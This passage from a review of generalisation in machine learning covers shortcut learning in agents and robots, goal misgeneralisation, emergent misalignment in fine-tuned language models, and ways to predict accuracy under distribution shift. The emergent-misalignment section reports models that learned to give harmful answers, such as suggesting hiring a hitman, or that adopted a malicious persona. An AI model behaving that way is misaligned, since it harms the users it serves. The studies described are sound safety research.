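| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using the last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No method that adds up the values of separate features could score below 0.125 on all agents, so this one achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. Earlier training matters, since using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse. The order of the stages matters less than the individual examples suggest, because ignoring it makes the predictions only slightly worse across all agents.

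Latent policy gradients identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs when the comparison included episodes that ended at neither object, and in 79.03% when it excluded them. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for fitted scores, which also compares only the two objects. Both figures come from agents used in the fitting, though results on held-out agents were almost as good by the main measure. The fitted scores also had an advantage because they used each agent's own choices, while latent policy gradients used only its training history.

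These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. Each agent had a single random seed, so some of the remaining error may be variation between seeds that no method could predict. The method needs a list of the features that might matter. The researchers could write one for these mazes because they had designed the objects, but it would not have included "the upper right corner", which is what the mouse had learned. Brown and Young eventually want to predict how several stages of training shape large AI systems, such as language models that change after fine-tuning, but nobody has a comparable list for those systems.

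### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot policies trained without any reward show a similar failure. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements. They usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and learn from demonstrations of each task. If the scene in the demonstrations consistently differs between tasks, even slightly, the model can tell what to do from the images and doesn't need the instruction.

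*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with two tasks that required picking up a bowl. Each task had its own camera angle in training, and the test paired each instruction with the other task's angle. The shortcut rate is the share of these test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. The table shows averages over three seeds for the largest difference between the angles.

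| Model | Success, familiar pairing | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |

All five learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine the outcome. The vision-language model inside the policy also mattered, but one that scored better on general benchmarks did not necessarily make the policy less prone to shortcuts. SmolVLA's rate of 0% reflects a loss of skill, since it carried out the instruction in only 10% of crossed episodes and did neither task most of the time. π0 kept its skill but reached for the wrong bowl.

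A physical robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. When only the cup's colour indicated the task, SmolVLA followed the instruction in 77.5% of crossed trials and had a shortcut rate of 0%. When a towel in the background also indicated the task, success fell to 47.5% and the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. For the version with the older vision-language model, the shortcut rate rose from 17.5% to 100%. These figures come from one trained copy per condition, with 40 crossed trials each.

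Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by training the visual part of the model so that the task was hard to recognise from the picture. For π0 in the bowl tasks, the shortcut rate fell to 0% and crossed success rose to 48%. For π0.5, the change worked in two of three runs, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

### Goals or learned features

Researchers can describe what these systems learned in two ways. For the CoinRun agent, one description is that it has the goal of reaching the end of the level. The other is that it has learned a feature, "more level to the right", that triggers movement, much as grass triggers the answer "cow".

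The best argument for the word "goal" is that it separates two failures with different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. A better world model will help if the agent fails because it predicts the world badly, but it can make things worse if the model of reward is wrong, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong end. Competence made the outcome worse for the agent with the misleading guide, which collected more penalties than an agent that merely broke down would have.

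Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether a path is more probable if it comes from an agent maximising some reward or from a fixed policy that optimises nothing. In a small grid, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a memorised route that failed from a new starting point. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

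The best argument for "learned feature" comes from the CoinRun agent. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall that ends the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's output fits "be at the wall", so there is no single goal to attribute to the agent as a whole. Brown and Young's results also fit this view, because their method predicts choices fairly well by adding up weights for colours and shapes. Any system that scored objects by their features and moved towards the higher score would have coherent preferences in their sense.

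Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Shah and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing some task well, and they require neither a desire nor an internal representation. In that sense the CoinRun agent has a goal, possibly several. Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion, "internally-represented goals", and behaviour in a maze or a platform game is weak evidence for those. A weighted feature combined with a general skill at navigation explains the results described here at least as well. The warning about competence still applies under that explanation, because it requires only that the skill can improve while the feature that directs it stays the same.

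## Language models that change broadly after narrow fine-tuning

The examples used to fine-tune a language model on one narrow task can fit more than one lesson, just as training in the coin game fit more than one goal. Suppose every example pairs a request for code with code that contains a security hole. These examples are equally consistent with a narrow lesson, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "give people answers that harm them", because the training set has no other kind of request to distinguish the two. Several large models have learned something closer to the broad lesson. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task.

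### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with vulnerable code, without comment or warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

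They then asked both models eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers selected these questions, so 20% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

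An open model that had only been pretrained also became misaligned, so the effect does not require post-training. This model answered everything with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a web application template, which makes its exact rate of misalignment hard to interpret. In the assistant version of that model, misalignment appeared after about 40 training steps and kept growing while performance on the coding task was still improving. Betley and colleagues therefore do not expect stopping early to prevent it.

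### The same code in a lesson

The most informative control used the same insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not show similar misalignment, and neither did models fine-tuned on secure code.

Both training sets contained vulnerable code, so the learned feature cannot be that code alone. The sets differ in whether the user asked for the vulnerable code or received it unknowingly. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning matters, not just the content of the messages.

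Another control used models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which researchers call jailbreaking. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned. By contrast, the models trained on insecure code typically refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

### Objections from the referees

The journal, *Nature*, published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. The first referee recommended acceptance and found the teaching control striking. The second still had substantial reservations after the first revision.

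One of the second referee's objections was that the mention of teaching in the teaching control is a strong, harmless cue, and the model may respond to it without inferring anything about intent. The authors pointed to later studies that found the same effect with bad advice in other fields, and to internal features that resemble malicious characters. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that the effect is general, but it does not show whether the model in the control inferred intent or only responded to the cue.

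The referee also objected that earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls refusals across many topics, so broad damage from narrow data should not be surprising. The authors have a stronger reply to this objection, which is that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas these models give harmful answers to harmless ones, and that the jailbroken models behaved differently.

The referee commented on the small set of test questions and noted that, on a second, preregistered set, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The authors replied that they wanted to show that the effect exists, not measure it precisely, and that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often on the second set. They declined to drop the word "emergent", which the referee considered a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems. They left defences to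 follow-up work.

Experts also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. Betley and colleagues say it surprised even researchers in the field, and the first referee agreed. These reactions came after the result was known, so they are weaker evidence than predictions recorded beforehand would be. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the original team found the effect by accident, so at least that team had not predicted it.

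### A persona that was already there

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects caused broad misalignment, as insecure code had, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not.

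The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the original model. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other features in the top ten respond to sarcasm or joke advice.

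This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed too. The result has also been found in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) raised misalignment in aligned open models to as much as 62% by steering single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activates those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

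The toxic persona may be only part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the work of Wang and colleagues, reports that other features became less active after fine-tuning and that reactivating some of them realigned the model. Many of the features that were best at realigning it did little to misalign the original model when researchers suppressed them.

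### A broad solution that is easier to learn

A persona feature explains how fine-tuning on a narrow task could make a model broadly misaligned, but not why training leads to this rather than to misalignment confined to the task. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. This resembles simplicity bias, except that how easy something is to learn depends on what the model already learned in pretraining.

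The narrow lesson can be seen as the broad one with an added condition, "but only when the request is for code". Every training request is for code, so learning the condition would not lower the loss, and gradient descent does not push the model to learn it. A persona feature that makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable does lower the loss immediately.

Some experiments support this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to see whether training could settle on a different solution. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss, though this does not prove that no such solution exists. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. This too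 caused broad misalignment. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the result suggests that the broad solution takes little information to specify.

### Inferring a role from the examples

On a third account, fine-tuning works like an inference about who would write such answers. An invented example shows how far this goes. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives a helpful role a weight of 1, a malicious role 1/1,000, and a role that sabotages code but is otherwise helpful 1/100,000. The helpful role writes insecure code 5% of the time when nobody asks for it, and the other two do so 80% of the time. If the user asks for insecure code, all three supply it 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

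| Role | Before | After 3 unrequested examples | After 3 requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.9% | 19.5% | 99.9% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Sabotages code only | 0.001% | 0.8% | 0.001% |

The last column reproduces the teaching control, the main experiment behind this account. The other columns show the underspecification. The malicious role stays 100 times as probable as the narrow saboteur however many examples are added, because both predict the same code. That ratio comes only from their starting weights, which are set by earlier training.

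Taken literally, the calculation goes too far. After 6,000 examples it would make the malicious role about 99% probable, whereas GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. (A malicious character could of course answer many questions harmlessly.)

Some direct signs of a role appeared in o3-mini's written reasoning. After training that rewarded incorrect answers, the model mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona, on substantially more prompts. The role-inference account is compatible with the previous two, since inferring a role could select a persona feature, and the selected role could also be the easiest solution to reach.

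### Evidence against a general evil persona

If fine-tuning switched the model to a general evil character, we would expect harmful answers to all sorts of prompts, including ones unlike the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 prompts from real chats. They measured how far the original model's internal activations for each prompt were from its average for the training prompts, and scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm.

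Prompts farther from the training data drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards.

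For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed four of the original models to act evil. The correlation averaged −0.08, against −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general persona change. But the correlation with the evil instruction varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo, it was about the same as after fine-tuning.

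Their experiments with formats are more persuasive. They rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions, and insecure code as conversational advice, without changing the content. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%.

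Models may learn different broad lessons from different datasets, rather than every dataset strengthening a single "evil" feature. The features that Wang and colleagues found are compatible with this, because models trained on different datasets activated different mixtures of them, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

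### Blocking the feature during training

If a persona feature causes the broad change in behaviour, developers could block it during fine-tuning, so that the model has to fit the examples another way. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training. Betley and colleagues cite it among methods that can substantially reduce misalignment.

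In a closely related experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions that were present in the model before any fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated training domains. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6%), so the effect depends on where the directions are removed. Developers also need to know which directions to remove. Olmo's rise to 15.28% shows that removing the wrong one can make the problem worse, at least after training.

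### Stating the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. During fine-tuning, every example includes an instruction that describes the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and this instruction is left out at test time. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training should change the model's behaviour less when the instruction is absent.

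In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code showed no emergent misalignment when given no instruction or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the misalignment remained, and the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it out. Even "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. The method had tied the trait to a cue broader than the sentence used in training. This gives some support to the second referee's suspicion that context could be hiding the trait in the teaching control.

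### Training on correct answers and on self-recognition

Further training on good answers can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. Its misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate realignment in its own experiments, but attributes most of it to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Fast recovery may therefore depend on a surface cue, although this does not show that it did for GPT-4o.

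In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the model's usual character instead. They gave a model pairs of news summaries, one its own and one by another model, and trained it to pick its own. The method doesn't depend on whether this involves real self-knowledge.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused emergent misalignment even though the preferences are harmless. Average misalignment on four tests was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Later training on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08, so the reversal was not specific to self-recognition.

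The results differed when the extra training came before the harmful fine-tuning, to prevent misalignment. Self-recognition was the only one of the four that improved GPT-4.1 on every test. In another model, training first on correct financial advice worsened the misalignment caused by later training on risky financial advice.

The researchers also mixed the original model's statements about itself into the harmful training data. In GPT-4.1, this reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting or mixing in ordinary harmless examples, and combining it with inoculation prompting worked better than either method alone. At its most effective, it required 50% more training examples, whereas inoculation prompting requires no extra examples.

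Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises a model's character rather than giving it a coherent evil one. Most of their fine-tuned models gave inconsistent and often wrong answers to "Who are you?", and training a model on random self-recognition labels made misalignment worse. The main exception is GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, the kind of data used in the original discovery. It still identified itself correctly, and their methods worked less well on it.

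### How far the likeness to shortcuts goes

Emergent misalignment has the same starting point as the cow classifier with two perfect cues, because a narrow rule and a broad one both fit the training data. More coding requests would not distinguish the two rules. That would take examples from outside the task, such as harmless answers to ordinary questions, which play the same role as the cow on sand. Correct answers within the task count equally against both rules, so they don't distinguish them, but they can still help by weakening both. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment only when 75% of the code examples were insecure, though for health advice 25% bad examples were enough.

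The two cases differ in what the model learns. The cow classifier goes wrong because it relies on the background of the picture. Fine-tuning has instead changed the language model's tendency to produce a certain kind of answer, and nothing in the prompt "I feel bored" is misleading. This is closer to a reward model's preference for long answers. The classifier's shortcut also usually makes it generalise too little, so it misses the cow on the beach, while the language model generalises too far from the bad conduct in the code examples.

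There is also no good intended rule that the model missed. The narrow fine-tuning taught it to write insecure code for people who had not asked for it, and a person who read 6,000 such answers might well conclude that the author was malicious. Goal misgeneralisation does not fit exactly either, since the harmful answers, as Betley and colleagues point out, are diffuse and do not seem to serve any goal.

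Shortcuts in the ordinary sense do affect when the misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a Python template. This included models that had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions. When Tagade and colleagues asked for a Python string, the GPT-4.1 model that still identified itself correctly also gave scattered answers. A safety test that uses only plain questions can therefore pass a model that misbehaves when a prompt looks like its training data.

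## Predicting accuracy under distribution shift

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model has its own scans long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them, but it wants to know how often the model will be right. This requires predicting average accuracy over many new scans rather than the output on a single unusual one. Without labels, the hospital can still use the model's accuracy on the old data, the new scans themselves, and records of how other models performed under similar shifts.

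### A bound from learning theory

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier with two classes. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the new distribution the target, T. Let H be the class of rules that training could return. For every rule h in H,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here εₜ(h) is the error rate on the target, and εₛ(h) is the error rate on the source, which an ordinary i.i.d. test measures. The divergence d compares how often rules disagree with each other on the two distributions:

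½·d(S, T) = the largest value of |Prₛ(h ≠ h′) − Prₜ(h ≠ h′)| for any two rules h and h′ in H

Counting disagreements requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate this term. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½·d, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

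In the first cow example, shape and background disagreed in 14% of training pictures. If backgrounds are random in use, the two disagree in 50% of pictures, so half the divergence is 0.36. Shape is the best single rule for both distributions and errs in 10% of pictures on each, so λ is 0.20.

| Rule and shift | Source error | ½·d | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule, backgrounds random | 5% | 36% | 20% | 61% | 50% |
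| Background rule, link reversed | 5% | 72% | 20% | 97% | 95% |
| Shape rule, backgrounds random | 10% | 36% | 20% | 66% | 10% |
| Shape rule, link reversed | 10% | 72% | 20% | 102% | 10% |

The bound is close to the actual target error for the background rule and far above it for the shape rule. It also doesn't help in choosing between them, because the divergence and λ are the same for every rule in H. Ranking rules by the bound is therefore the same as ranking them by source error, which selects the background rule.

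Nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled data. In the bank example, borrowers default more often in a recession. Suppose the new applicants have exactly the same incomes and savings as the old ones, so the divergence is zero, but the outcome has changed for 20% of them. Any fixed rule is wrong about each of those applicants either before the recession or during it, so λ is at least 0.20. If no outcome had changed, λ could be close to zero, yet the bank would have received the same applications. Ben-David and colleagues concede that estimating λ requires labelled target data, and that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments they assumed that λ was negligible.

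The divergence, d, can also be too large for the bound to be useful. It can be approximated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which is the check for distribution shift that Geirhos and colleagues mention. One minus the sum of the classifier's two error rates gives a lower estimate of ½·d. Networks could trace the chest X-rays to their hospital almost without error, which would put ½·d close to 1. The bound would then allow any error rate on the target data, although the pneumonia network's performance fell only moderately at the outside hospital.

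With finite samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of H. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 word features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the allowance alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They use the bound to explain why accuracy falls more between some types of product than others, rather than to forecast the error rate itself. As the theory suggests, the easier it was to tell two types of product apart, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other.

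### A straight line through thousands of models

A worst-case bound has to cover shifts that may never occur. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) instead examined shifts that researchers commonly study. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy.

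Both axes use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors. On these axes, the points for many shifts fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

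The table shows how much of the variation between models such a line explained.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected again by much the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected again | 219 | 0.996 |
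| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy falls, but by a predictable amount. A later fit for CIFAR-10.2 gave a = 0.768 and b = −0.287, so a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would score about 76% on CIFAR-10.2, and one with 95% would score about 84%. Training for longer, changing the model's size or adding more data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

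A high R² is easier to get when the models differ a lot in quality, as these did. It is therefore consistent with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet but very different accuracy on some corrupted versions of it. Those copies would all sit at almost the same point on the horizontal axis, so a line fitted across many models would not predict the differences between them.

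Miller and colleagues also reported shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. One shift added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. Another was Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not restore the linear relationship.

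### Estimating the line from agreement

To use the line as a forecast, one needs a and b, and fitting them directly takes labelled OOD data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong:

Agr(h, h′) = Pr(h(x) = h′(x))

They plotted each pair of neural networks by its agreement on familiar data and on new data, again with probit axes. Agreement followed a line only in the cases where accuracy did, and in all of those, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On Camelyon17, neither followed a line closely, with an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

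A hospital with several networks could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old scans and on the new ones.
2. Fit a line to these pairs. If they scatter widely, stop, because accuracy probably doesn't follow a line either.
3. Put the model's accuracy on the old data into the fitted line and read off the forecast.

Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points on datasets where the agreement line holds. The fitted lines in their paper also allow a rough check of step 3. For a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they give these forecasts:

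| New data | From the accuracy line (needs labels) | From the agreement line (no labels) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Artificial fog | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Artificial snow | 75.4% | 76.3% |

The forecasts without labels are all a little too high, and the one for CIFAR-10.2 is 4.5 points too high. (CIFAR-10.2 was also the only one of six datasets on which the two slopes differed significantly.)

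The match between the slopes seems specific to neural networks. In other models, such as random forests, the agreement line often had a different slope from the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues call the result unintuitive, and as of 2022 nobody had fully explained it.

Predicting accuracy from agreement cannot work for every shift. Suppose that every network in the collection follows the background, and that any two agree on 98% of pictures because they occasionally misread a background. If backgrounds become random, the networks still agree on 98%, so the agreement line predicts no change in accuracy, although accuracy has fallen from about 95% to 50%. As with λ, the same unlabelled pictures are compatible with very different sets of right answers. The method works when networks make different errors on new data, which is not the case when they all share a shortcut.

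### How a shortcut can reverse the slope

Baek and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Mania and Sra that derives the accuracy line from a single assumption, that a weaker model seldom gets an input right when a stronger model gets it wrong. The shape rule is weaker on the training distribution, but it gets a cow on sand right when the stronger rule gets it wrong.

The first cow example shows what this does to the slope. Take models that read both cues equally well and differ only in the share q of conflicts in which they follow shape. Let β be the share of pictures in use whose background points to the right animal. Then

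accuracy as in training = 0.95 − 0.05q

accuracy in use = β + (0.90 − β)·q

| Background right in use (β) | Background rule (95% in training) | Shape rule (90% in training) | Change in use per point gained in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | +1 |
| 92% | 92% | 90% | +0.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | −8 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | −17 |

The slope turns negative as soon as the background becomes less reliable than shape, even if the link between background and label does not reverse. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar theoretical condition, which is that the non-causal correlations must either reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data.

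Models also differ in general skill, which pushes the slope the other way. For example, a set of models might all follow only the background, but some can't make it out in a fraction of pictures and have to guess. With β at 70%, a model that never guesses scores 95% in training and 70% in use, while one that guesses in a fifth of pictures scores 86% and 66%. These models lie on a rising line even though they all rely entirely on the shortcut and would have done better in use with the shape rule, which scores 90%. So a rising line is weak evidence that a benchmark contains no harmful shortcut, unless the models tested differ in how much they rely on one.

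Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on several real-world datasets. They conclude that where the relation is inverse, researchers who follow the common practice of choosing models by in-distribution accuracy will discard the ones that do best on new data without ever finding out.

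Even without a shortcut, noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the answer, can be enough to produce a negative relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). One explanation is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using something that distinguishes that example, and nuisance features can provide this. Relying on them may barely reduce accuracy on familiar data but reduce it a lot once their values shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that larger datasets do not solve the problem and may make it worse.

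### What benchmarks with a line can test

On many popular out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks, plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does as well as methods designed to beat it, and in-distribution accuracy correlates positively with OOD accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these results are better explained by the choice of benchmarks than by shortcuts rarely doing harm in practice. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the correlation disappears when a shift meets them. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the correlation, so these datasets are poor tests of shortcut reliance.

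Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from the same work. In one collection of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who still need treatment. If the patients at a second hospital had also been treated, the tube would still be a good cue there, and models that used it would still fit the pattern in which higher accuracy on the first collection goes with higher accuracy at the second hospital.

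A linear trend across a whole dataset can also hide a subset where the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy, and checked the result on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

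| New data | Examples | Largest subset with a negative relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

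For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole collection and −0.60 in the subset. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including diseases of the lining around the lungs. Among the wildlife pictures, those outside the subset tended to show a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, as in training, while those in it showed animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

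The optimiser is set up to find a negative relation, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. The held-out models rule out a chance pattern specific to the models used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. But better models would also get mislabelled pictures "wrong" more often, and the search cannot distinguish these from pictures with misleading backgrounds. Mislabelling is a more plausible explanation for 6% of the sketches than for 77% of the X-rays. The contrast between daylight and infrared is better evidence of a shortcut, because it points to a feature that can be tested.

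The two sides disagree more about how to use the facts than about the facts themselves. If a new site resembles those in the benchmark, a park can reasonably use the line to predict which of five models will identify the most animals there. But the line is almost no help in finding out whether a model depends on daylight.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining can change the linear relationship between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that, on wildlife images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both groups followed the same line.

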